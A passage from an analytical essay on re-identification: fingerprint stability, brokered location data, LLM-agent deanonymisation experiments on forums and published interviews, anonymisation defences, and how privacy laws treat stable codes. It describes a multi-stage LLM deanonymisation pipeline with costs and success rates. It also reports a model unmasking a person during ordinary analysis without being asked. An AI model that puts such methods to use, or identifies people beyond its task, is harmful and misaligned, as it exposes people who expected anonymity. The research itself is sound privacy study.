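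Reading more attributes makes a fingerprint more distinctive but also gives it more ways to change. Andriamilanto and colleagues found that more than 90% of attributes were unchanged after nearly six months. With 216 attributes, that still leaves up to about 21 that changed, and a change in any one of them produces a different hash. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking research, reports that 80% of fingerprints change within ten days.

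An experiment at the German university FAU measures both the uniqueness and the stability of fingerprints. By early 2026 it had 4,667 participants, some of whom had joined in 2016. In FAU's preliminary *Statistics*, 95.1% of fingerprints were unique among the participants, but only 26.7% were both unique and stable. Half of the fingerprints that were both lasted about three weeks or less. The share of unique fingerprints would be lower in a larger group, so the duration is the more useful result.

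*What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (2026) examines WebGPU, an interface that gives websites access to the graphics chip. Of 80 browsers that returned to the test page, 62 had the same conventional fingerprint every time, but only 45 did when the researchers added the new graphics measurements to the fingerprint. Few websites seem to use WebGPU so far. The researchers found signs of it on 56 of 7,477 popular sites.

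A tracker can also match a new fingerprint to an earlier one that is nearly the same. Crichton and colleagues cite a test in which this method followed browsers for 51 days on average, but in a group of only 1,000 to 2,000 users. In larger groups, false matches become a problem. One published method wrongly matches just 0.61% of pairs of different browsers, but among 100,000 browsers that is about 610 wrong candidates for each right one.

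Browsing habits can help narrow down who a user is. Crichton and colleagues tried to recognise people after their code changed, using only the websites they visited, in two years of data with about 150,000 users a day. Given enough browsing data from before and after the change, their model picked the right user in 71.5% of cases. Someone who clears their cookies but keeps reading the same local newspaper and model-railway forum may therefore still be recognisable.

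### A commercial service at work

All these experiments used methods that researchers had chosen. For *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting*, Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2026) became customers of Fingerprint Pro, a commercial service that gives each visitor to a website a code. They visited their own test site, cleared the cookies, changed one browser attribute and visited again. For 13 of the 26 attributes tested, the service returned the same code, although an ordinary hash of the attributes would have changed.

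The service also sets cookies that last a year, or usually a week in Apple's Safari. When the researchers kept the cookies, they got the old code back even after changing the browser, operating system and IP address together. Without cookies, the service still recognised Brave, a privacy-oriented browser, and Firefox in strict mode from the same IP address, but not when the researchers also hid that address. Tor and Firefox's strongest anti-fingerprinting setting prevented recognition in either case.

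This tolerance makes the codes less precise. The researchers generated 1,000 different, realistic Mac fingerprints, and only 66.7% received a unique code. Cookies and IP addresses would separate some real visitors who share a code. The test covered one company, and each return visit was immediate, so it doesn't show how long the service can follow someone whose browser changes over months.

Websites also use fingerprints to detect fraud, so finding a fingerprinting script doesn't prove that anyone is tracking visitors for advertising. *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting* (2024) describes an experiment that altered browsers' fingerprints and recorded how the adverts changed. The results indicate that advertisers use fingerprints for tracking and targeting, which counting unique fingerprints could not have shown. But watching adverts doesn't reveal how many people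 a company recognises correctly, and *SoK* still lists the real impact of fingerprinting at scale as an open problem.

### Names from traded location data

Data brokers sell phone locations labelled with advertising identifiers instead of names. In 2018 the *New York Times* examined one company's database, which recorded locations to within yards. Fortune (2018) reported that the newspaper identified and contacted a number of the people in it. In 2019 the newspaper's reporters examined data from over 12 million phones and wrote that they had "easily traced" a *Washington Post* journalist (quoted by the press-freedom group CPJ).

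The German news site Netzpolitik and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk later obtained a dataset from Germany. It held 3.6 billion locations, according to BornCity's *US data brokers offer 3.6 billion location data*. The reporters identified a sample of the people in it to check that the data were genuine, according to heise's *Trade in location data as a security risk*.

They and their partners then analysed about 278 million locations from Belgium, which brokers had given them as free samples. *Targeting the EU* describes how they grouped the locations by advertising identifier and looked for the places where each group clustered, usually a home and a workplace. For a detached house, the resident's name was often on the doorbell. In other cases, they could find residents in a telephone directory or on a website.

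The reporters found the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. Two of the five confirmed that the data showed their home, workplace and movements. A digital-rights activist and a journalist also confirmed that data about them was correct, but the activist had given the reporters her advertising identifier, so her case is evidence that the data was accurate, not that the reporters' method of finding people worked.

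Attacks on hospital files and film ratings did not show whether anyone outside research would have both the data and a reason to search them. Here brokers were offering the data to potential customers, and the reporters needed no special access or advanced statistics. De Montjoye, who led the study of phone records, told The Markup about another case in which somebody had identified a Catholic priest using data from the dating app Grindr.

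However, these investigations give no success rate, because the reporters do not say how many people they tried and failed to identify. The Belgian data contained up to 2.6 million identifiers, some possibly fakes that brokers had added to make the dataset look larger. The reporters concentrated on sensitive buildings such as the European Commission's headquarters, where they counted 264 devices. The data contained about 107 locations per identifier on average, but the activist's phone appeared only once, which was too little for anyone to find her home. People who live in detached houses with their names on the door are also easier to identify than tenants in a tower block.

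Buyers can also use the data without learning anyone's name. Cox (2026), in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, reports on an internal document showing that the American border agency used location data from the advertising industry to track phones. Locate X, a commercial tool, lets customers follow a single phone by its advertising identifier. Krebs on Security describes a recording in which a private investigator used the tool to map all the phones seen over time at a mosque in Dearborn, Michigan.

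## Experiments with language models on ordinary text

The voter-list and Netflix attacks relied on columns shared by two datasets, such as birth dates or film ratings. Forum posts and interviews have no columns, so someone had to read them and pick out the quasi-identifiers, as two reporters did with the AOL searches. This took hours for each person, but language models can now do it in minutes.

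### Guessing age, place and income

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. In one example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a manoeuvre typical of Melbourne, and GPT-4, the best model in the test, named the city.

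GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label for 85.5% of the attributes. Agreement was highest for sex (98%) and lowest for income (63%), with 86% for location and 78% for age. The researchers had read the same users' comments and labelled whatever they felt fairly sure about, on average two attributes per user. Nobody checked the labels with the users, so the result shows that a model can replace a careful human reader at about a hundredth of the cost, but not how often either of them is correct.

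A correct profile can also fit many people. Melbourne has about five million residents, so if ages were spread evenly over 80 years, about 31,000 of them would be women aged 47. Staab and colleagues suggested that an attacker could then search public records for the person, but did not test this. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system by Du and colleagues that inferred attributes with 85 to 92% accuracy. Its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to identify the people.

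### Scientists in published interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Of those interviewed, 125 were scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which a scientist discussed published work, and used a model with web search to look for the publication. The model found the right one for six of them. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents to process. Few people work on any one specialised research problem, so a description of a project narrows the search quickly. The scientists gave some of the identifying details only because the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions.

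Li compared the methods, results, dates and team make-up in each interview with those in the proposed publication, and rejected one of the seven matches to which the model gave its highest confidence ratings. A correct match identifies the scientist only if the publication has a single author. Some of the remaining six matches were to theses, which have a single author. A match to a paper with several authors gives a short list of names.

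Ko, Jeong and colleagues (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026), Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026), and Lermen and colleagues all searched the same collection.

| Researchers | Interviews searched | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who discussed published work | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 |
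| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 |

None of the researchers had a list of the participants, so they could not fully verify any of these matches. Lermen and colleagues' system named 11 scientists, but the researchers rejected two because the interviews contradicted the scientists' academic profiles. Wen and Li repeated their searches. Of the 72 interviews for which a model had confidently named someone, only 42 produced the same name in at least three of four runs. They found the 43rd match by another route. Repetition removes random guesses, but a model can still name the same wrong person every time.

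Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to have their transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li thought participants could reasonably have expected anonymity, because the interviewer had told the largest group that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them. Some scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills.

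### From forum posts to a name

Lermen and colleagues tested re-identification on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the correct identities were known. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames, and an AI agent then searched the web for the person. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Its recall, the share of all users it identified correctly, was 67%, and its precision, the share of its identifications that were correct, was 90%. Each search cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. In two smaller tests with Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%, and precision between 72% and 90%.

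It is hard to tell how much of this success was due to the search engine. The researchers therefore built a second attack, which looks for a person in a fixed list of accounts and has four stages:

1. *Extract.* A model turns each person's posts into a short profile of jobs, places, interests and habits.
2. *Search.* Another model converts each profile into a series of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar numbers. The closest accounts, for example the top 100, form a shortlist.
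3. *Reason.* A model compares the shortlist with the target and picks the likeliest account, or none.
4. *Calibrate.* Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker accepts only those above a chosen threshold.

They tried this on 987 people with LinkedIn profiles, looking for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
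|---|---|---|
| Adapted from the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full attack correctly identified about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 90% precision added about 90 correct names and 55 wrong ones, for a total of about 535 correct identifications and 59 mistakes. An advertiser might accept that error rate, but relying on it would be reckless for an employer trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint.

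The 0.1% is one person out of 987. It understates the older method's ability, because that method was designed for film ratings and was applied here to a list of 332 attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages. Lermen and colleagues made a fairer comparison with 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both the site's main film forum and a smaller one. Both methods used the same films, ratings and dates, which a model had extracted from the posts. At 99% precision, the new attack linked the two sets of posts for 2.8% of users, and the old one linked none.

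These percentages are low because almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users with one shared film to 48.1% for those with ten or more. Card purchases showed the same pattern.

Language models have less of an advantage when the data are already in a table. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack with 1,000 subscribers. Given two films with slightly wrong ratings and dates, an agent using GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 60% for the better version of the original method and 53% for an agent using Claude 4.5. With four or more films, all of them succeeded more than 90% of the time.

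Ko and colleagues also studied the AOL search logs. They left out histories in which users had identified themselves, for example by searching for their own names, and chose 40 of the rest in which the same places, jobs or interests kept recurring. For ten of these, an agent proposed a name that fitted public records. Because the researchers had picked promising cases, ten in 40 is not a success rate for the logs as a whole, but the attack clearly doesn't depend on people searching for themselves.

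### People who are not on the list

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test accounts were easier to identify than typical ones. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real names, which were removed only afterwards, so they had little reason to be careful about what they posted. Recall would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous. The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still be similar for ordinary accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly about them more often.

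Even if that is true, precision can fall a long way. Every target in the LinkedIn test had an account on the list, whereas a real attacker will often look for people who have none. Let π be the share of targets who are on the list. Of those, the attacker names a share t correctly and a share f wrongly. Of the targets who are not on the list, the attacker gives a name for a share g anyway. Then

precision = πt / (πt + πf + (1 − π)g).

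Suppose that t is 50%, and that f and g are both 1%.

| Targets who are on the list | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 33% |

The attacker is equally careful in all three rows. Two-thirds of the names in the last row are wrong because the attacker has many more chances to name someone who merely resembles the target.

Lermen and colleagues examined this problem by splitting Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, as if they came from two accounts, and adding people who had no match. They report that the attack could reach at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, the attacker could wrongly name someone for only about one in a million of the people without a match. The test included about 5,000 such people, so a single mistake among them would have meant an error rate of one in 5,000 and cut precision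 to about 4%. The claim therefore depends on the attack making no mistakes in a sample far too small to show that mistakes are that rare.

Their evidence about longer lists of candidates is better. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If the trend continues, recall would be about 45% with a million.

### Writers whom the model already knows

Hacker News and Reddit posts are probably in the training data of most language models, so some of the identifications could come from memory. Lermen and colleagues note that models did better when they reasoned for longer, which memory alone would not explain. Wen and Li measured the effect of memory more directly. They generated 822 artificial interviews from the web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed the names. The best models identified 47 to 48% of these people with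 web search, and three models that anyone can download identified 15 to 28% without it. All of these people had a public presence, and the results varied widely by profession. On average, models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web search and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, a current Anthropic model, named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, so the model can't have remembered who wrote them and must have recognised their authors from their other writing. The model also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

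Conference reviewers and prolific Reddit users have written far more in public than most people. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified who wrote 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown. Most people are therefore much harder to recognise than one would expect from the 55% figure. The risk is greatest for someone who publishes a lot under their own name and also writes anonymously. The scaling law of 2025 predicted that programs which recognise writing style would soon fail in large groups, but that prediction now looks wrong for well-known writers.

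### Whether rewriting prevents identification

People usually anonymize a text with a program that detects and removes names, places, dates and similar details. Staab and colleagues ran a commercial tool of this kind on the Reddit comments, and GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%. Such a tool deletes the word "Melbourne" but leaves indirect clues such as "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with the city.

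*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these tools on artificial conversations about invented people with realistic American demographics. It counted a person as re-identified if a model could still recover a direct identifier, or if the remaining facts gave the model more than a one in five chance of picking the right person from the US population. On average, the tools left 44% of people identifiable when the text stated the details in a standard form, and 69% when it used slang or unusual formats. When the text only implied the details, the tools reduced the share of identifiable people only slightly, from 32% to 28%.

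A more elaborate method uses one model to guess a person's attributes and another to rewrite the text until the guesses fail. With a list of the exact attributes to hide, it reduced the 44% to 2%. With a general list like the one in a standard tool, 56% of people remained identifiable. Anyone who publishes interviews faces the same difficulty, because they can't know in advance which detail will identify a participant.

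Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to solve this by having a model with web search look for the risky details in each interview before another model rewrote them. They tested several methods on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had matched to a person or a small group. Three models then tried to re-identify the speakers. The last column gives the share of facts about the speakers and their views that another model could still recover.

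| Treatment | Still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Names and similar details masked | 26–40 | 96% |
| Rewritten once by a model | 11–33 | 87–97% |
| Rewritten repeatedly, fixed list of attributes | 10–12 | 66% |
| Rewritten after a search for risky details | 0–7 | 69–76% |
| Words randomly replaced, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Words randomly replaced, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59% |

Searching for risky details first protected speakers better than the fixed list did, and kept slightly more information. But it offers no guarantee, and one attacking model still identified up to seven speakers. The last two rows use differential privacy, with ε applied to each word. At ε = 10, nothing useful was left of the interviews. At ε = 140, the mathematical guarantee is practically meaningless, and the text still lost two fifths of its information.

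Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of their artificial interviews that at least one model had identified. Masking names reduced the average success rate from 75% to 62%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34%, although several models treated the false details as transcription errors. The 34% average understates the risk because an attacker can try more than one model. At least one model could still identify 99 of the 143 interviews (69%) after the replacements. False details also make an interview less useful for research and may lead an attacker to the wrong person.

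Telling the model not to identify anyone reduced the average further, to 22%. Such an instruction can't stop an attacker who controls the model's instructions, but it can prevent accidental identification. In another of Ko and colleagues' experiments, agents received two small tables with one person in common and a request for ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of these tasks without being asked to. When it was told to protect privacy, it did so in only 7%, and its analysis was slightly worse.

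Most of these tests protect one text at a time, but people leave many. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) proposes judging a rewriting method by whether an account's whole history can still be linked to its author. The same problem arises with questions to an AI assistant. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines services that forward people's questions to AI companies without their names, and finds that users remain largely vulnerable to re-identification even when the questions are rewritten. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, with names and email addresses masked. No single conversation identified anyone, but the agent correctly named one member of the group by combining a workplace, a research topic, a rough location and the dates of some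 events.

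## What the statutes say and the reasons for including stable codes

Suppose Anna Berg installs a weather app that gives her phone a random code and keeps the code for a year. The company stores each of her requests under the code, with the time and the town she asked about. She has never entered her name, and the company has no list connecting codes to names. Privacy laws differ on whether this code is information about her.

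| Law | Whom it binds | Whether it covers the code |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (European Union) | Most organisations that handle data about people in the EU | Yes, if someone could realistically use the code to single her out |
| Health privacy rule (United States) | Health-care providers, insurers and their contractors | Not in a weather app, but usually in a hospital's app |
| Consumer Privacy Act (California) | Larger businesses and sellers of personal data | Probably |
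| Children's online privacy rule (United States) | Services for children under 13, or that know a user is under 13 | Yes, if the code can be used to recognise a child across different services |

### The code under European law

The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced in 2018, already covered people who could be identified "directly or indirectly", for example through an identification number. In its *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007), the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national regulators that the EDPB later replaced, took identifying people to mean distinguishing them from others. One of its examples is a shelter where asylum seekers hide their real names. The shelter gives each person a number, keeps its notes under that number and uses a photograph to connect the number to the person. The notes then concern an identified person, although the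 staff don't know the person's name.

Article 4(1) of the GDPR keeps most of the old definition, as the law firm White & Case observes, but adds location data and "an online identifier" to the examples. The weather app's code is an online identifier, but the data is personal only if someone can identify a person by reference to the code.

Recital 26 of the GDPR, which helps to interpret the regulation but is not binding, includes singling out among the means of identification to consider. The text allows two readings. A company could argue that singling out is therefore only a step towards identification, and that Anna Berg is not identifiable until somebody could find out who she is. On the Working Party's wider reading, which the EDPB follows, distinguishing her from other users already identifies her. Courts have since ruled on the separate question of whose ability to identify someone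 counts.

Recital 30 says that codes from devices and apps may leave traces that others can combine with other information to profile and identify people. It describes a risk and does not make every code personal data. The Working Party gives the example of researchers using the number "123" for different people in different towns and years. If nobody can recover the town or year, the number may not be traceable to anyone, so it might not be personal data.

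Identifiability also depends on how long a company keeps the data. According to the Working Party, a company that will delete data after a month can judge identifiability by what is possible in that month, but one that keeps data for ten years must consider what may become possible in the ninth year. The weather company therefore has to consider what may become possible over the next year.

Article 4(5) defines pseudonymised data as data that nobody can attribute to a specific person without additional information, which the controller must keep separately and protect. The hospital's code "P-7731", with its key locked away, meets this definition. The weather company's code doesn't quite fit, because the company never had a key, so the code has to be judged directly under Article 4(1). The Working Party was too optimistic when it wrote that one-way cryptography generally produces anonymised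 data, because a phone number that has simply been hashed is not anonymised.

Article 11 deals with controllers that don't need to know who people are. The weather company does not have to collect names just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it cannot identify Anna Berg, her rights to see, correct, erase or transfer the data do not apply unless she provides information that identifies her. She could, for example, send the company the code from the app's settings. The company still needs a legal basis for using the data and must keep them secure.

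Article 11 is also relevant to the dispute about singling out. It presupposes that data can be personal even if their controller cannot identify the person, so a company can't escape the GDPR merely by showing that it doesn't know its users' names. But "identify" in Article 11 must mean more than recognising a returning phone, because otherwise the article would never help a company that uses stable codes.

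### American rules for patients, consumers and children

American privacy law is divided by sector and state. In June 2026, a House panel discussed a Republican proposal for a general federal law, as Roll Call reported in *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

The federal health privacy rule applies to health-care providers, insurers, companies that process their claims, and contractors who handle patient data for them. It does not cover an ordinary weather company, but it does cover a hospital that offers patients an app and stores a phone's code with their appointments. The hospital may release that data as de-identified in one of two ways.

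One way is Safe Harbor, the standard tested on hospital data from Maine and Vermont. The hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses, IP addresses and device identifiers. The last item on the list is "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", so the hospital must remove the app's code even if it doesn't count as a device identifier. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Guidance from the US health department, HHS, gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "former president of the State University". But having read studies of re-identification does not by itself count as actual knowledge.

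The rule exempts a code that the hospital adds so that it can re-identify records later. The hospital may not derive the code from information about the patient, use it for any other purpose or disclose how to reverse it. A random code such as "P-7731" can therefore remain in a file that the rule no longer protects, but under the GDPR the same file is still personal data for the hospital that holds the key. The app's code does not qualify, because the app also uses it to recognise the phone.

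The other way is to have an expert determine and document that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small". HHS sets no number for this, because the risk depends on the recipient and on what other data are available. Some experts certify a file only for a limited time. An expert could in principle approve a file containing a code. HHS allows hashes made with a secret key if nobody discloses the key, but treats hashes made without a secret key as identifying.

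The *California Consumer Privacy Act* covers "unique identifiers" that can be used to recognise a consumer, a family or a device linked to them over time and across different services. Examples include cookies, mobile advertising identifiers, customer numbers and unique pseudonyms. The definition also includes "probabilistic identifiers", which identify a person or device with a certainty of "more probable than not". A browser fingerprint can therefore count even if it sometimes matches the wrong browser.

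A code that only the weather app can read might not be usable "across different services". It is probably still personal information in California, because the California Consumer Privacy Act's general definition covers information that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or household. The California Legislature's *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) clarified that personal information can exist in various formats, including AI systems that can output it. Its later bill, *CA SB435*, concerned the definition of publicly available information, not codes.

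For children under 13, the wording about different services matters more. The federal rule's list of personal information, in eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions*, includes a persistent identifier only if it can be used to recognise a user "over time and across different websites or online services". If a children's weather game does not share its code, the code may fall outside this item. If the game sends the code to an advertising network that also receives it from other games, the item covers it.

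Even then, the company doesn't need a parent's consent if it collects only the code and uses it only for "internal operations". These include personalising content, preventing fraud and limiting how often an advert appears, but not behavioural advertising or building a profile of a particular child.

The 2025 amendments, in the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), added biometric identifiers and more government-issued identifiers, and most operators had to comply by 22 April 2026. The statute allows the FTC to add any identifier that lets someone contact a specific individual, and the FTC considers a targeted advert a form of online contact. Companies asked the FTC to cover biometric identifiers only when an operator is using them for recognition, rather than whenever they "can be used" for it. The FTC refused, partly because the narrower wording would encourage operators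 to collect sensitive data and keep it for later use.

Two developments in 2026 had left the definition of persistent identifiers unchanged as of June. In February the FTC announced that it would not act against operators who collect personal information solely to check users' ages, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026). In June the House passed a children's privacy and safety bill that key senators opposed, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*.

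Australia's Privacy Act covers information "about" an identifiable individual, and in a 2017 case on a journalist's phone records the Federal Court ruled that the individual must be a subject of the information. In Australia, a company could therefore argue that requests stored under a code are about a phone, and so are not personal data. That argument is weaker in Europe, where the data need only *relate to* a person. The Working Party gives the example of a taxi firm that tracks its cars to send the nearest one. The data describe the cars but also relate to the drivers, because the firm could use them to check who is speeding or resting.

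### Different treatment without a name

Suppose Anna Berg checks the pollen forecast on her phone every morning. To an advertiser who wants to sell her allergy tablets, the phone's stable code is more useful than her name, because other people may share the name and the code is unique to her phone. An insurer could use the same record of her visits to show her a higher price. If the law protected only named people, she would have no right under it to object to either use.

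The Working Party wrote that when a company collects data specifically to pick people out, it would be "a sheer contradiction in terms" to claim that those people are not identifiable.

But not all different treatment calls for legal protection. The app also treats her differently when it remembers that she prefers Celsius. And an advertiser doesn't need a code to show ads for allergy tablets to everyone who opens the pollen page. The code lets the company act on her past behaviour, and the harm depends on how the company uses that ability. The children's rule reflects this by allowing a code to be used without a parent's consent for personalising content, but not for behavioural advertising. Different treatment is therefore a good reason to bring the code within the law, but not to apply the same restrictions to every use of it.

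The argument is also weaker for a tablet that a family shares, because the record mixes several people's behaviour and any of them may see the advert. California avoids some of this difficulty by mentioning families, households and devices in its definitions.

### A year of facts under one code

A code that isn't linked to a name can be linked to one later. Anna Berg might email the company about a fault and include her code, or save her home address to get a local forecast. Suppose the chance of such a link is 0.5% each day. The chance of at least one link is then 14% over 30 days and 84% over a year.

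One such event attaches her name to everything stored under the code, including requests from months earlier. If the app used a new code every day, and nothing else linked the codes, the same event would reveal only one day's requests. The 0.5% is invented, and real risks vary widely between users, but the calculation shows why it matters how long a code is used and how far back the stored record goes.

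If the law applied only once a name was attached, a company might by then have collected a year of data without a legal basis or a deletion date, and might have passed copies to others. Applying the law from the start limits how much data can be exposed. The Working Party takes this approach to a transport company that keeps a register of photographs of graffiti "tags" on its vehicles. The company doesn't know who the vandals are and may never find out, but it keeps the register to identify them, so the register contains personal data from the beginning.

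But this reason doesn't justify covering every code. If a company stores only a preference for Celsius under a code, keeping it for a year adds almost nothing that could lead to a person's name. The case for protecting such a code would have to rest on how the company uses it.

### Numbers in place of names

If a law applied only to names, a company could replace every name with a number and carry on as before. The Working Party reported that regulators had met controllers who argued that they handled only scattered facts without names, although their processing made sense only if they could pick out individuals and treat them in a certain way.

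The history of cookies suggests that companies adapt to narrow limits. According to Georgetown Law's *Digital Fingerprinting* (2026), originally only the site that had set a cookie could read it. Within two years, advertising networks had got round this by serving adverts from their own domains across thousands of sites. Later privacy controls assumed that tracking relied on something stored on the user's device, which the user could delete, but fingerprinting needs no such storage. These limits applied to a technology and not to the legal meaning of personal data, but they show how a definition tied to one kind of identifier could lead companies to switch to another.

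A law could prevent the substitution more narrowly, by allowing codes and restricting how people use them. The American health rule does this with its exception for re-identification codes. But the rule does not restrict what anyone does with properly de-identified data, and HHS does not require recipients to sign an agreement. A recipient outside the health sector who worked out that P-7731 was Anna Berg would generally not break the rule. If a law covers the code itself, some duties still apply after the data are passed on.

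If coded data carried exactly the same duties as named data, companies would have less reason to remove names. The Working Party recognised this and wrote that the rules could apply more flexibly to data with traceable pseudonyms, because the risk to people is usually lower.

### A law of everything

Nadezhda Purtova objected in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that the European definition of personal data is growing without limit, because almost anything can be information, data can relate to a person through its purpose or effect, and better technology makes more people identifiable. Her example is a nightlife street in Eindhoven where sensors recorded noise, movement and the weather to predict and influence visitors' behaviour. On her reading, even the rainfall data could be personal. She argued that a law with such demanding duties cannot work if it applies to everything, and that lawmakers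 should look for a different basis for preventing harm from information.

The Working Party anticipated part of this in 2007. It warned against stretching the law to situations it wasn't designed for, but preferred a broad definition with flexible duties to a narrow one that left people unprotected. That answer is only partly convincing, because the Working Party's own caution leads to the expansion that Purtova describes. In its example, the IP addresses used at an internet café may identify nobody, because the café doesn't ask customers who they are. Yet the Working Party says an internet provider that can't tell these addresses from others should treat them all as personal data, "to be on the safe side".

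Her objection is weaker for stable codes than for rainfall data. Rain falls on everyone in the street, so a record of it reveals little about any one visitor. A code that stays with a visitor's phone would link readings from across the street into a history of that person. Lawmakers could narrow the definition considerably and still include such codes.

### Degrees of identifiability

In *The PII Problem* (2011), Paul Schwartz and Daniel Solove proposed three categories of information instead of two. Information about an *identified* person would receive full protection. Information about an *identifiable* person, whom someone could identify but probably won't, would carry duties such as security and transparency. It would carry no right of access or correction, because a company would have to identify people to honour those rights. Information with only a remote risk of identification would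 be free of these duties. Data could move up a category as the risk grew, for instance when a year of locations accumulated under one code.

IAPP's *Recital 26, the Digital Omnibus and why deidentification statements are becoming inevitable* similarly criticizes the GDPR for treating personal data as "a yes-or-no proposition". The European Commission has proposed amending the definition of personal data. The criticism is right that the threshold is binary, but it overlooks how much the duties vary among data that count as personal. Article 11 already removes the rights that Schwartz and Solove wanted to remove, for much the same reason.

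A scale based on the chance of naming someone requires an estimate of that chance, and the company that makes the estimate benefits if it is low. Tests of data at the Safe Harbor level gave match rates from 0.013% to more than 10%, depending on what the attackers knew. The scale also leaves out people whom a company will never name. An advertiser that uses codes and has no interest in names could fall in a lower category while choosing what each person sees and pays.

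Schwartz and Solove were right that strict duties for every identifier can backfire. In 2025 the FTC considered treating more of children's usernames as personal information, because children may use the same name on several sites. It decided against this, partly for lack of evidence and partly because operators cannot check for reuse and would probably treat every username as personal information. Services that now collect no personal information would then have to ask for some to contact parents for consent.

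The better solution is to count a code like Anna Berg's as personal data and let the company's duties depend on what it does with the code. People can also exercise rights without giving their names. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer a setting that sends websites an opt-out signal, according to CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025*. A website can act on the signal by recognising the browser, without asking who is using it.

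## Court rulings on whose ability to identify counts

Suppose a hospital sends a consultant a code and a cholesterol reading for each patient. One row is "P-7731, 6.2". The hospital has a key that connects P-7731 to Anna Berg. The consultant has no key and nothing to match the row against. The row is personal data for the hospital, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether it is also personal data for the consultant. On the *absolute* view of identifiability, the row is personal data for everyone as long as somebody can identify Berg. On the *relative* view, it is personal data only for those who could realistically identify her, alone or with someone's help.

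Recital 26 of the GDPR refers to means that the controller or "another person" might use, which allows both views. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has taken the relative view in a series of rulings since 2016, but it has often accepted that a holder of data could do a good deal to identify people.

### Internet addresses and vehicle numbers

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the German state because federal websites kept their visitors' IP addresses. An IP address is the number a device uses to connect to the internet. Breyer's was dynamic, meaning it changed with each connection, so the websites could not identify him from it. His internet provider could, because it knew which customer had used which address at what time.

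In *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court held that no one person needs to have all the information required for identification. It then considered whether a website operator could reasonably obtain the information held by the internet provider. German law did not let the provider give a name directly to the operator, but after a cyberattack the operator could go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider. The Court therefore ruled that a dynamic IP address is personal data for an operator with such legal means, and left the German courts to confirm that German law provided those means.

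The Court's reasoning was relative because it asked what this operator could do, though supporters of the absolute view could welcome the result. The Court interpreted the operator's ability broadly. The operator could obtain a name only after an attack and with help from two other parties, so it was very unlikely that anyone would identify an ordinary visitor this way. The ruling did not stop websites from keeping addresses, since the Court accepted that protection against attacks can be a legitimate interest.

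The Scania ruling of 2023 concerned vehicle identification numbers, which manufacturers assign to every vehicle. EU rules require manufacturers to give independent repairers and parts dealers information about vehicles, and a German association of parts dealers sued the truck maker Scania for better access. Scania needed to know whether handing over the numbers would disclose personal data.

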